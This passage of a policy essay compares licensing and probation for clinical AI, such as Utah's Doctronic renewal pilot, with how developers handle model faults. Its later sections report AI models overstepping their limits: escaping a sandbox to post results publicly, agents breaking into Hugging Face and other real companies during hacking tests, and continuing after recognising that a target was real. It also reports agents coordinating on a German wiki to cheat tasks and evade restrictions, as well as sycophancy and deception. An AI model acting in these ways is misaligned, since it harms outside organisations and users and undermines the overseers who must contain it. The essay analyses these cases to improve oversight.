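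A bigger limitation is that reviewers judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, the record would show no sign of the gap and the physician might well agree with the AI. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argued in June that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, and asked for independent validation and reporting of adverse events.

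Schedule B lists how often the AI agrees with physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, does set one. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system must agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall below those thresholds.

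Legion's standard may be too strict, however, or may count agreement differently. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that Utah officials prepared for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that physicians agreed with Doctronic's system about as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors routinely differ on one renewal in eleven, no doctor could reach 98% either. How dangerous the disagreements were matters more than how often they occurred, and the state rated them as generally mild in its analysis.

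Meeting even a strict pass mark is weak evidence of reliability when the sample is small. A system that physicians disagreed with 3% of the time would still have about a one-in-eight chance of passing Legion's first stage.

### What 250 cases can show

By the rule of three, if physicians check 250 renewals and find no dangerous ones, they can be 95% confident only that the rate of dangerous renewals is below roughly 1.2%, or one in 83. If they found none in all 1,250 cases in the first two phases, the limit would be about one in 417. To exclude a rate of one in 10,000, they would have to review about 30,000 renewals without finding a dangerous one.

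One serious error in 417 renewals would be far too many for a drug that millions of people take. The system is probably much safer than that, since most renewals are routine and the state removed some riskier drugs before launch. But those reasons come from background knowledge about prescribing, and the 250 cases add little evidence to it. Like the driving test, the cases are more useful as a screen for gross incompetence.

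Counting injured patients in phase one would be even less informative, because a physician has the chance to stop every bad renewal. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is good news about the AI and a physician working together, but weaker evidence of how the AI would do alone.

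According to the same page, outside specialists tried to make the system misbehave and found potential weaknesses when users were deliberately hostile. The office judged that existing safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

### The Medical Licensing Board objects

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April 2026 to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement, because the doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a side effect, and that patients who keep refilling without that judgement can spend years on outdated treatment.

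The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and reminded the Board that its role is advisory. In a footnote, they suggested that the members had sidestepped the open-meetings law by writing a letter. A Doctronic spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the company was taking part in the process "as designed" (*Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*).

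The state's reply is reasonable for April 2026, when every recommendation went to a physician. Suspending the system then would have protected few patients and stopped the collection of evidence. But the Board's objection applies mainly to the later phases, when renewals go out before any physician has seen them. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) made this argument in May, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

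The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) argues that refills today often don't get a fresh judgement. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they can't see.

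The office acknowledges in the memo that this comparison has limits, since a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her. It also concedes that past test results and health records help most with long-term illness, which is the pilot's main focus.

It considered requiring patients who want a renewal to either provide access to their health record or have a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to agree to one of these and record the reasons given by those who decline. One reason was that a requirement might exclude some of the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no regular primary care provider. Another was that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring.

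That second reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memo. A few pages later, the office proposes requiring recent lab results for the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of the diuretic chlorthalidone. All four drugs were on the list. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and requiring regular physician visits for patients on long-term prednisone. The state has since removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital.

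The Board did not get the suspension it wanted, but the pilot became stricter within weeks. The Board and the office now discuss new proposals in a joint working group before the state approves them.

### Who pays for a mistake

The agreement leaves patients free to sue, but Doctronic tried to discourage them through its terms of service. In these, the company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its service created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Its published rules now bar companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

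Companies must also insure themselves or hold a policy that explicitly covers AI-initiated clinical risks. Doctronic says it has a "first-of-its-kind" AI malpractice policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). A policy can compensate an injured patient even if its price doesn't depend on the company's record. Basing the price on that record, known as experience rating, would require a history of claims, and there is hardly any. Mello told Marketplace that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor, mostly because the question hasn't been brought to them.

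The agreement also removes a sanction that human prescribers face. A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, but in Schedule A of the signed agreement, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy nevertheless tells the public that the standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". The protection matters most after phase one, when a renewal can reach the pharmacy before any physician has looked at it. If the system then makes a bad decision, the named physician may be safe from discipline, and the AI has no licence for the state to revoke. The state can still end the agreement, which would stop every renewal at once.

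### The pilot at the end of 2026

In August 2026 the pilot was still in phase one, and the state had started an independent review of the results. The review addresses part of the criticism of Doctronic's reviewers, but only if the new reviewers can look beyond the record the AI compiled.

Meanwhile Utah expanded the programme with three more clinical pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medication without human review, as Vaidya (2026) reported on 6 October in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. The pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). These tasks are harder than renewal because the AI assesses patients no doctor has diagnosed yet. The state will have outside evaluators vet future proposals,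 but none vetted Doctronic's before launch.

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October. The pilot's 12-month term ended later that month. The office can extend it only by making a new decision, and there seems to be no public announcement of whether it did. The independent reviewers do not seem to have published their findings either. The office must give the legislature a public report before 30 November each year, which should cover the agreements in force.

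### Proposals to license clinical AI

The state's slides for the Board list four possible long-term approaches to follow the pilot. One copies physician licensing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing would handle enforcement afterwards. The other three are AI that works under a physician's oversight, structured clinical trials, and monitoring throughout a model's life for harm, bias and declining performance.

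Bressman and colleagues proposed licensing clinical AI in November 2025. They compared the process to a doctor's residency and discipline, and called for a public database. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel followed with a proposal in May 2026. The Cicero Institute, a think tank, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model laws for state legislators, have produced model bills based on the idea.

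Utah's pilot is an early trial of the residency idea. A senior doctor supervising a resident can examine the patient herself, but Doctronic's reviewers depend on the AI's account. In a digital residency, reviewers would learn more if they called some patients or read their full health records before seeing the AI's recommendation.

A licence could also require a new round of full review for any update that makes the system more willing to prescribe. Unlike a resident who finishes her training, the system can change after physicians have checked it. Doctronic's co-founder Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many of its escalations too cautious. That may be sensible, but the tuned system would be more permissive than the one physicians checked, and Schedule B does not restart the count of 250 after a change.

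An AI should be easier to discipline than a doctor in some respects. Doctronic has to log every decision, so an investigator doesn't have to rely on memories or on a patient who complains years later. Withdrawing permission also removes every copy of the system at once. But American medical boards often fail to act on evidence they already have, and a licence would not fix that by itself. In Utah, the body with the most medical expertise could only ask for a suspension. Any law would have to specify who can suspend an AI and on what evidence.

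A public database would be more open than the one for doctors, where patients cannot see reports on individuals. It would also help regulators, because without shared records a system that failed in one state could start afresh in the next, as doctors once did. Doctronic has already spoken to officials in Arizona, and Texas and Wyoming have programmes like Utah's. The database would need to list how many renewals each version of a system had handled, so that regulators could compare error rates.

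### Is device regulation enough?

Some people would argue that clinical AI needs no licence because the United States already regulates medical software as a device. The FDA reviews many such products before they go on sale. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and they can recall faulty devices, often by updating the software. A single federal system would also spare companies from applying to 50 state boards.

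Recalls show that this system does find faults. In a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Regulators or makers therefore caught many of the faults early, but the review before sale had missed problems that soon appeared in use. This supports closer supervision in the first year, which probation would provide.

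The recall count is a limited measure of safety. A recall may concern a minor fault, and a device may have no recall because it is safe or because its users don't report problems. Reporting also works best for malfunctions, such as a crash or a wrong measurement, where somebody can identify a defect. When an AI renews a drug that a careful doctor would have stopped, the software may have worked as its maker intended, and the harm looks like the patient's illness getting worse.

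State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, so device regulation cannot be enough for this system. If the FDA changed its mind, its review could replace part of a state licence under Utah's own licensing model. The state would still have to decide which medical tasks the AI may do and how closely a physician must supervise it.

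Licensing could also lead to deaths by delaying useful systems. The office's memo cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's co-founder Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription, including its cost. An AI that renews prescriptions in minutes could help some people who have this difficulty, especially in rural counties with few doctors. After three months, however, the office had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for the later phases. Measuring from the start whether patients keep taking their medicines would show how much a longer probation harms them.

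## A chatbot update withdrawn by its maker

Utah can end Doctronic's pilot at any time, but nobody had licensed ChatGPT when its maker, OpenAI, released a faulty update in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company had chosen the tests and interpreted the results, and it made the decisions to release and withdraw the update itself.

The update made GPT-4o, the AI model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI published a short explanation just after the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and a much fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI admitted that besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

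### What changed in training

To train an update, OpenAI first shows the model many examples of ideal answers. The model then writes its own answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

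An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5. Without anyone having decided that it should, training rewards flattery once the main signal's share falls below two thirds.

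### The tests it passed

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's personality and of abilities such as maths and coding, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the update seemed to like it.

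None of these tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The A/B test had a deeper weakness because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on ratings of the same kind for the update. A driving test would have a similar weakness if it used only the route the learner had practised.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

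Unlike the driving instructors in West and Hall's study, OpenAI's testers could take their concerns to the people who decided on the launch. Their warning failed because it was vaguer than the numbers that favored launching.

### Five days in April

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained, and some probed the fault. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

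OpenAI watched user feedback and internal data over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Few licensing authorities have acted that fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Even if each had used it on only one randomly chosen day of the week, more than 200 million people would have used it in the three days before the first fix. A dangerous new driver endangers far fewer people, even over the months it can take to reach six penalty points.

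Nobody knows how much harm the update did. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It argues that the update made an existing pattern much worse, but its writer did not know how often this happens. Such harm is harder to count than car crashes, which usually leave damage that somebody reports. A person who takes a chatbot's bad encouragement may never connect the result to the chatbot, and no authority was collecting such cases.

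### Who could have withdrawn it?

| | New driver in Britain | Doctor in the United States | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects failures | Mainly the police | Patients, colleagues and hospitals | Users and OpenAI |
| Who decides on withdrawal | The DVLA, automatically at six points | The state medical board | OpenAI |
| Could an outside body compel it? | Yes | Yes | No licensing body existed |
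| What record remains | Points on the licence | Board orders and Data Bank reports | Two accounts by the company |

A court could perhaps have ordered OpenAI to withdraw the update, but it would have been very unlikely to do so within five days. Governments have since become more involved. In 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to initially limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, under a review that was officially voluntary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

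An outside regulator would probably not have prevented the launch of the GPT-4o update, because it would have seen the same good results and might have given the testers' unease even less weight than OpenAI did. After the launch, it would almost certainly have responded more slowly than OpenAI. A power to compel withdrawal matters most when a company wants to keep a harmful product on the market, and by that Sunday OpenAI had little reason to. Users were complaining, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the fault. We therefore can't infer from this episode what a developer would do about a less obvious fault that kept people talking to the chatbot for longer.

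The public record is thin in a different way. Willison compared OpenAI's longer account to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a system goes down. But OpenAI wrote it voluntarily, and used the name GPT-4o for both the faulty version and its replacement. A business checking the model's history would have needed to know which version it had used and when. OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected users to barely notice the change. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

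The company still decides what those explanations contain. The chief executive of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, has conceded the same about his own company's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### Release in stages

OpenAI now releases its most advanced models in three stages, which it set out in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes them in detail:

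| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, in their ordinary work | The model's own training, filters and monitoring |
| Release | The public and businesses | The model's own training, filters and later investigation |

A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. Risk rises sharply when staff begin using the model, because it can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI monitors everything its most advanced models do at this stage and reviews the resulting warnings again before release. Outside testers also examine the most capable models before release.

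OpenAI had already seen staff use reveal behavior that no earlier test had caught. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which it gave to a limited number of employees. In one evaluation, the model was told to post results only to an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on a public website.

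OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

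This is much closer to a medical residency than anything in the GPT-4o episode. The model did real work while people watched, lost its permission when it failed, and got it back after correction. The replay is weaker evidence than the weeks of use afterwards, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those same failures in mind. During those weeks, the model could fail in new ways.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

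After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch. Until then it had used its tests for deception mostly to track progress. It seems to have acted on this promise on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

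The decision probably had a commercial cost. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. The decision was also the opposite of the one in April 2025, when good results outweighed a worry about behaviour. But OpenAI confirmed the news only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it that day, so we can't tell whether OpenAI would have announced it otherwise.

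Shelving a model is also a weaker step than revoking a licence, because it keeps the model from the public but does not by itself stop the company from using it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that checks before public release do nothing about a model that misbehaves during training or staff use, for example by sabotaging AI research. OpenAI's review before staff use at least partly addresses this.

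### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it internally for research to make future models more capable. The concern is that AI could speed up its own development faster than people can make it safe.

The rule resembles a ban on night driving for new drivers, but a finished model does not improve during the wait. The two weeks help only if researchers use them to study the model and Anthropic extends the wait when they find a problem. The announced rule sets the length of the wait but does not require the model to pass a test at the end.

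Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the wait as hopelessly short. If AI started to improve itself and Anthropic then trained six more generations of its models, he argues, the six waits would add up to only 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate a slowdown. Amodei described the wait as a small first step.

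### Probation on the developer's terms

These stages limit what a model may do at first, and people watch how it behaves. When a doctor or driver is on probation, somebody else also decides when it ends. In Utah, Doctronic's system cannot move to the next phase without the state's approval. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. If employees disagree about whether to publish an incident, the same advisory group decides.

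Developers have a good argument for keeping control. They can see how a model behaves across millions of conversations, while a regulator would have to ask for the data. They can also change the model within hours, as OpenAI did that Sunday night. If every update needed outside approval, an urgent fix might need it too. OpenAI adds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so somebody has to watch it in use and be able to stop it.

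Critics reply that the company also profits from the release. Amodei concedes in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected academics' responses. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

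Carmakers, however, must meet safety rules that apply to all of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that AI developers' policies had much in common but that each was unique. GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's standard, and another company might have released the same model. OpenAI says it will work with other developers on voluntary industry standards, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers legal requirements, including those of the EU's AI Act.

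Chatbot users also have no licensing board to appeal to. A patient can take a complaint about her doctor to the state board, and the doctor can contest the board's decision. Someone who thinks a new version of ChatGPT is dangerous can complain to OpenAI, but the company may already have considered the problem and released the version anyway.

The speed of the rollback is a strong reason to let developers respond first to a fault. It is a much weaker reason to let them decide alone when a model is ready, because that decision is rarely urgent and is the one OpenAI got wrong. In November 2026 the company began a pilot in which METR and three other organisations assess its models and safeguards from the inside, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This lets outsiders see the evidence, which is more useful than a right to object without seeing it.

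Even with better oversight, staff use can miss some problems. OpenAI's employees are well placed to notice a model that breaks out of its restrictions while writing code. They are less likely to use it as a lonely or delusional person might, and sycophancy probably harms such people most. OpenAI also promised an optional early test for some users, but volunteers are unlikely to be typical either.

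### Models that nobody can roll back

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone because ChatGPT runs on servers the company controls. Users didn't have to install anything or even know about the fault. A developer can't do this with an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run. It can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but copies of the old one keep working.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for licensing advanced models, said developers should monitor models after release and respond to what they learn. Both are difficult with open weights, because the developer can't see what people do with private copies, and its response reaches only those who choose to accept it.

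An authority could still order the developer and the websites that distribute the model to take down the files, which would stop most new downloads. It could also order hosting services, which run models on their own computers for paying customers, to stop offering this one, and order businesses to remove it from their products. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes security duties for hosting services and for companies that offer AI to the public, so regulating them separately from developers is already under discussion.

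The effect of such an order would depend largely on the model's size. The largest models need expensive hardware that few people own, so cutting off the hosting services would stop many users. But a small model can run on a laptop without a hosting service. People can also modify a model and share it under a new name, and hosts abroad may ignore the order.

Suppose that hosting services and large businesses account for 95% of a model's use, and that all of them obey the order. The remaining 5% would include hobbyists and researchers, but also anyone who had kept a copy to misuse it. The order would remove most of the danger from a fault like sycophancy, which mainly harms ordinary users, but far less of the danger from a model that could help somebody plan an attack.

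Open weights make accountability easier because outside researchers can keep a faulty version and study it. Only OpenAI can do that with the GPT-4o update it withdrew. But releasing the weights is the one step a developer can't reverse, so it makes sense to put the probation before it. A developer could offer the model through its own servers for some months, fix the problems users find, and then publish the weights.

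## AI agents that broke into outside systems

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack so that they know which safeguards it needs. In these tests, the model works as an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by acting on computers, and it is supposed to attack only practice targets. In spring and summer 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into real companies' systems during such tests. Meta disclosed similar incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Developers had not yet released most of these models to the public, so the harm occurred at a stage that release rules do not cover.

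### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for answers to the security test they were taking. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

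Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its AI-assisted monitoring flagged. Its staff shut the attacker out and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data.

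On 20 July, OpenAI connected strange activity inside its network to the break-in at Hugging Face. An alert the day before had led its staff to the activity, and they found credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies then compared their findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

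Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert and had blocked it completely by the next day. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and locked away the model's files.

OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the same security test but advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and they took it offline. The leaders in charge of incident response did not understand why the messages mattered. Security testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

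OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face published its account.

### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, when it saw signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the incidents.

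All three incidents involved test environments run by Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models for several developers. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four test runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from that system to get further in. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when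 it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developer intends. The false information about internet access supports that view. The view fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well, because the model continued after recognising that it was in a real company's system.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had caused the incidents, or about one in 23,500. If it had reviewed a random 10% of the runs, as Utah may do with Doctronic's renewals in phase three, it would have had a 53% chance of missing all six. Anthropic found them because it had kept the transcripts and checked every run in which a model could have reached the internet, but nobody had looked for this problem in the three months after the first incident.

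### Google and the reporting gap

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, also in tests run by Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the fictional target again had the same name as a real company. The model guessed passwords in one case and used publicly available credentials in the other two. It stopped after identifying the companies as real. Irregular said it had told the relevant developers in late July and fixed the problems on its side. Google said it had contacted the affected organisations.

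Google publicly confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal approached it. It had not disclosed them because it did not consider them misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge. Google called the episode a case of "mistaken identity".

That may describe the model's behaviour accurately, but it is a poor reason for silence. A company whose password an agent has guessed needs to change it, whatever the agent believed. Other developers also needed to know that a testing firm's supposedly sealed environment was open. A reporting duty based on what happened to outsiders would have covered all of these incidents without anyone having to decide whether a model was misaligned.

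### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents also took over part of DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. From May, they used it as a message board. In more than 15,000 edits, they shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. When a moderator began deleting their posts in June, the agents made backup copies on other pages, as medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026) reports.

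Outside researchers found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes how they traced it. About half the users had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly afterwards. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

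OpenAI then acknowledged its role. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI підтверджує «інцидент у вікі» з захопленням німецького форуму*, the company said that it had treated misalignment mostly as a research question, to be reported in research publications, and that it was time to define standards for sharing such incidents. By contrast, it had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a conventional security incident. So whether the public heard within days or months depended partly on how the company had classified the event.

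| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July, but without OpenAI's name |
| Anthropic's three incidents | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google's three incidents | May | Apparently Irregular | Late July, according to Irregular | 18 September |
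| OpenAI and the wiki | From May | A moderator, by June | Some weeks before September | 4 September |

### OpenAI's pause and halt system

OpenAI had another containment failure in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

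That would have saved only a few hours in July. The longer delay came before the order to stop, as 22 days passed between the alert that staff decided not to act on and the alert that made them stop the test. OpenAI is now writing rules that address this delay, covering which behaviour staff must escalate and who may order a pause. METR reported in October that outside testers had found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July.

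### What the victims lacked

A traffic officer who sees a car run a red light can read its number plate. A public register links the plate to the car's keeper, and the officer's report goes to an authority that can impose a penalty. She doesn't need to know the driver or have the driver's cooperation.

Hugging Face had a record of thousands of actions, far more evidence than most traffic officers have, but nothing in it identified the agents' owner as a license plate identifies a car's. Identifying the owner took both companies' records, and OpenAI opened its investigation because of a separate alert. If the agents had left OpenAI's own network alone on 19 July, Hugging Face might have waited much longer to learn who owned them.

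The wiki's moderator was worse off, able to see and delete the edits but with no obvious person to call. An internet address can partly substitute for a license plate, because public records show which company controls it, but in this case it led to a cloud provider with many customers. The names the agents gave themselves were more specific but less reliable, since anyone could sign an edit "OpenAIResearcher".

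Victims can report a break-in to bodies such as the police, but these bodies are not designed to find and stop an agent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) appeared on 20 July and attributed the breach to an autonomous agent, but named no owner. Such a list helps researchers, but it gives no one the power to order an agent switched off. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their models, but only months after the events.

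### Building a number plate for agents

Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several tools that could serve the same purpose as plates and registers. Together, an identifier shows which agent acted, a registry shows who is responsible for it, logs record what it did, and expiring or revocable permissions let somebody stop it.

**Agent identifiers.** In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier and recording which system it belongs to. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 and being able to look up facts about all 747s. Identifying the instance matters because one model may run as millions of agents at once, and a victim usually wants to stop one without shutting down the rest. The identifier could link to information about the system's safety certificates,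 past incidents and contact details.

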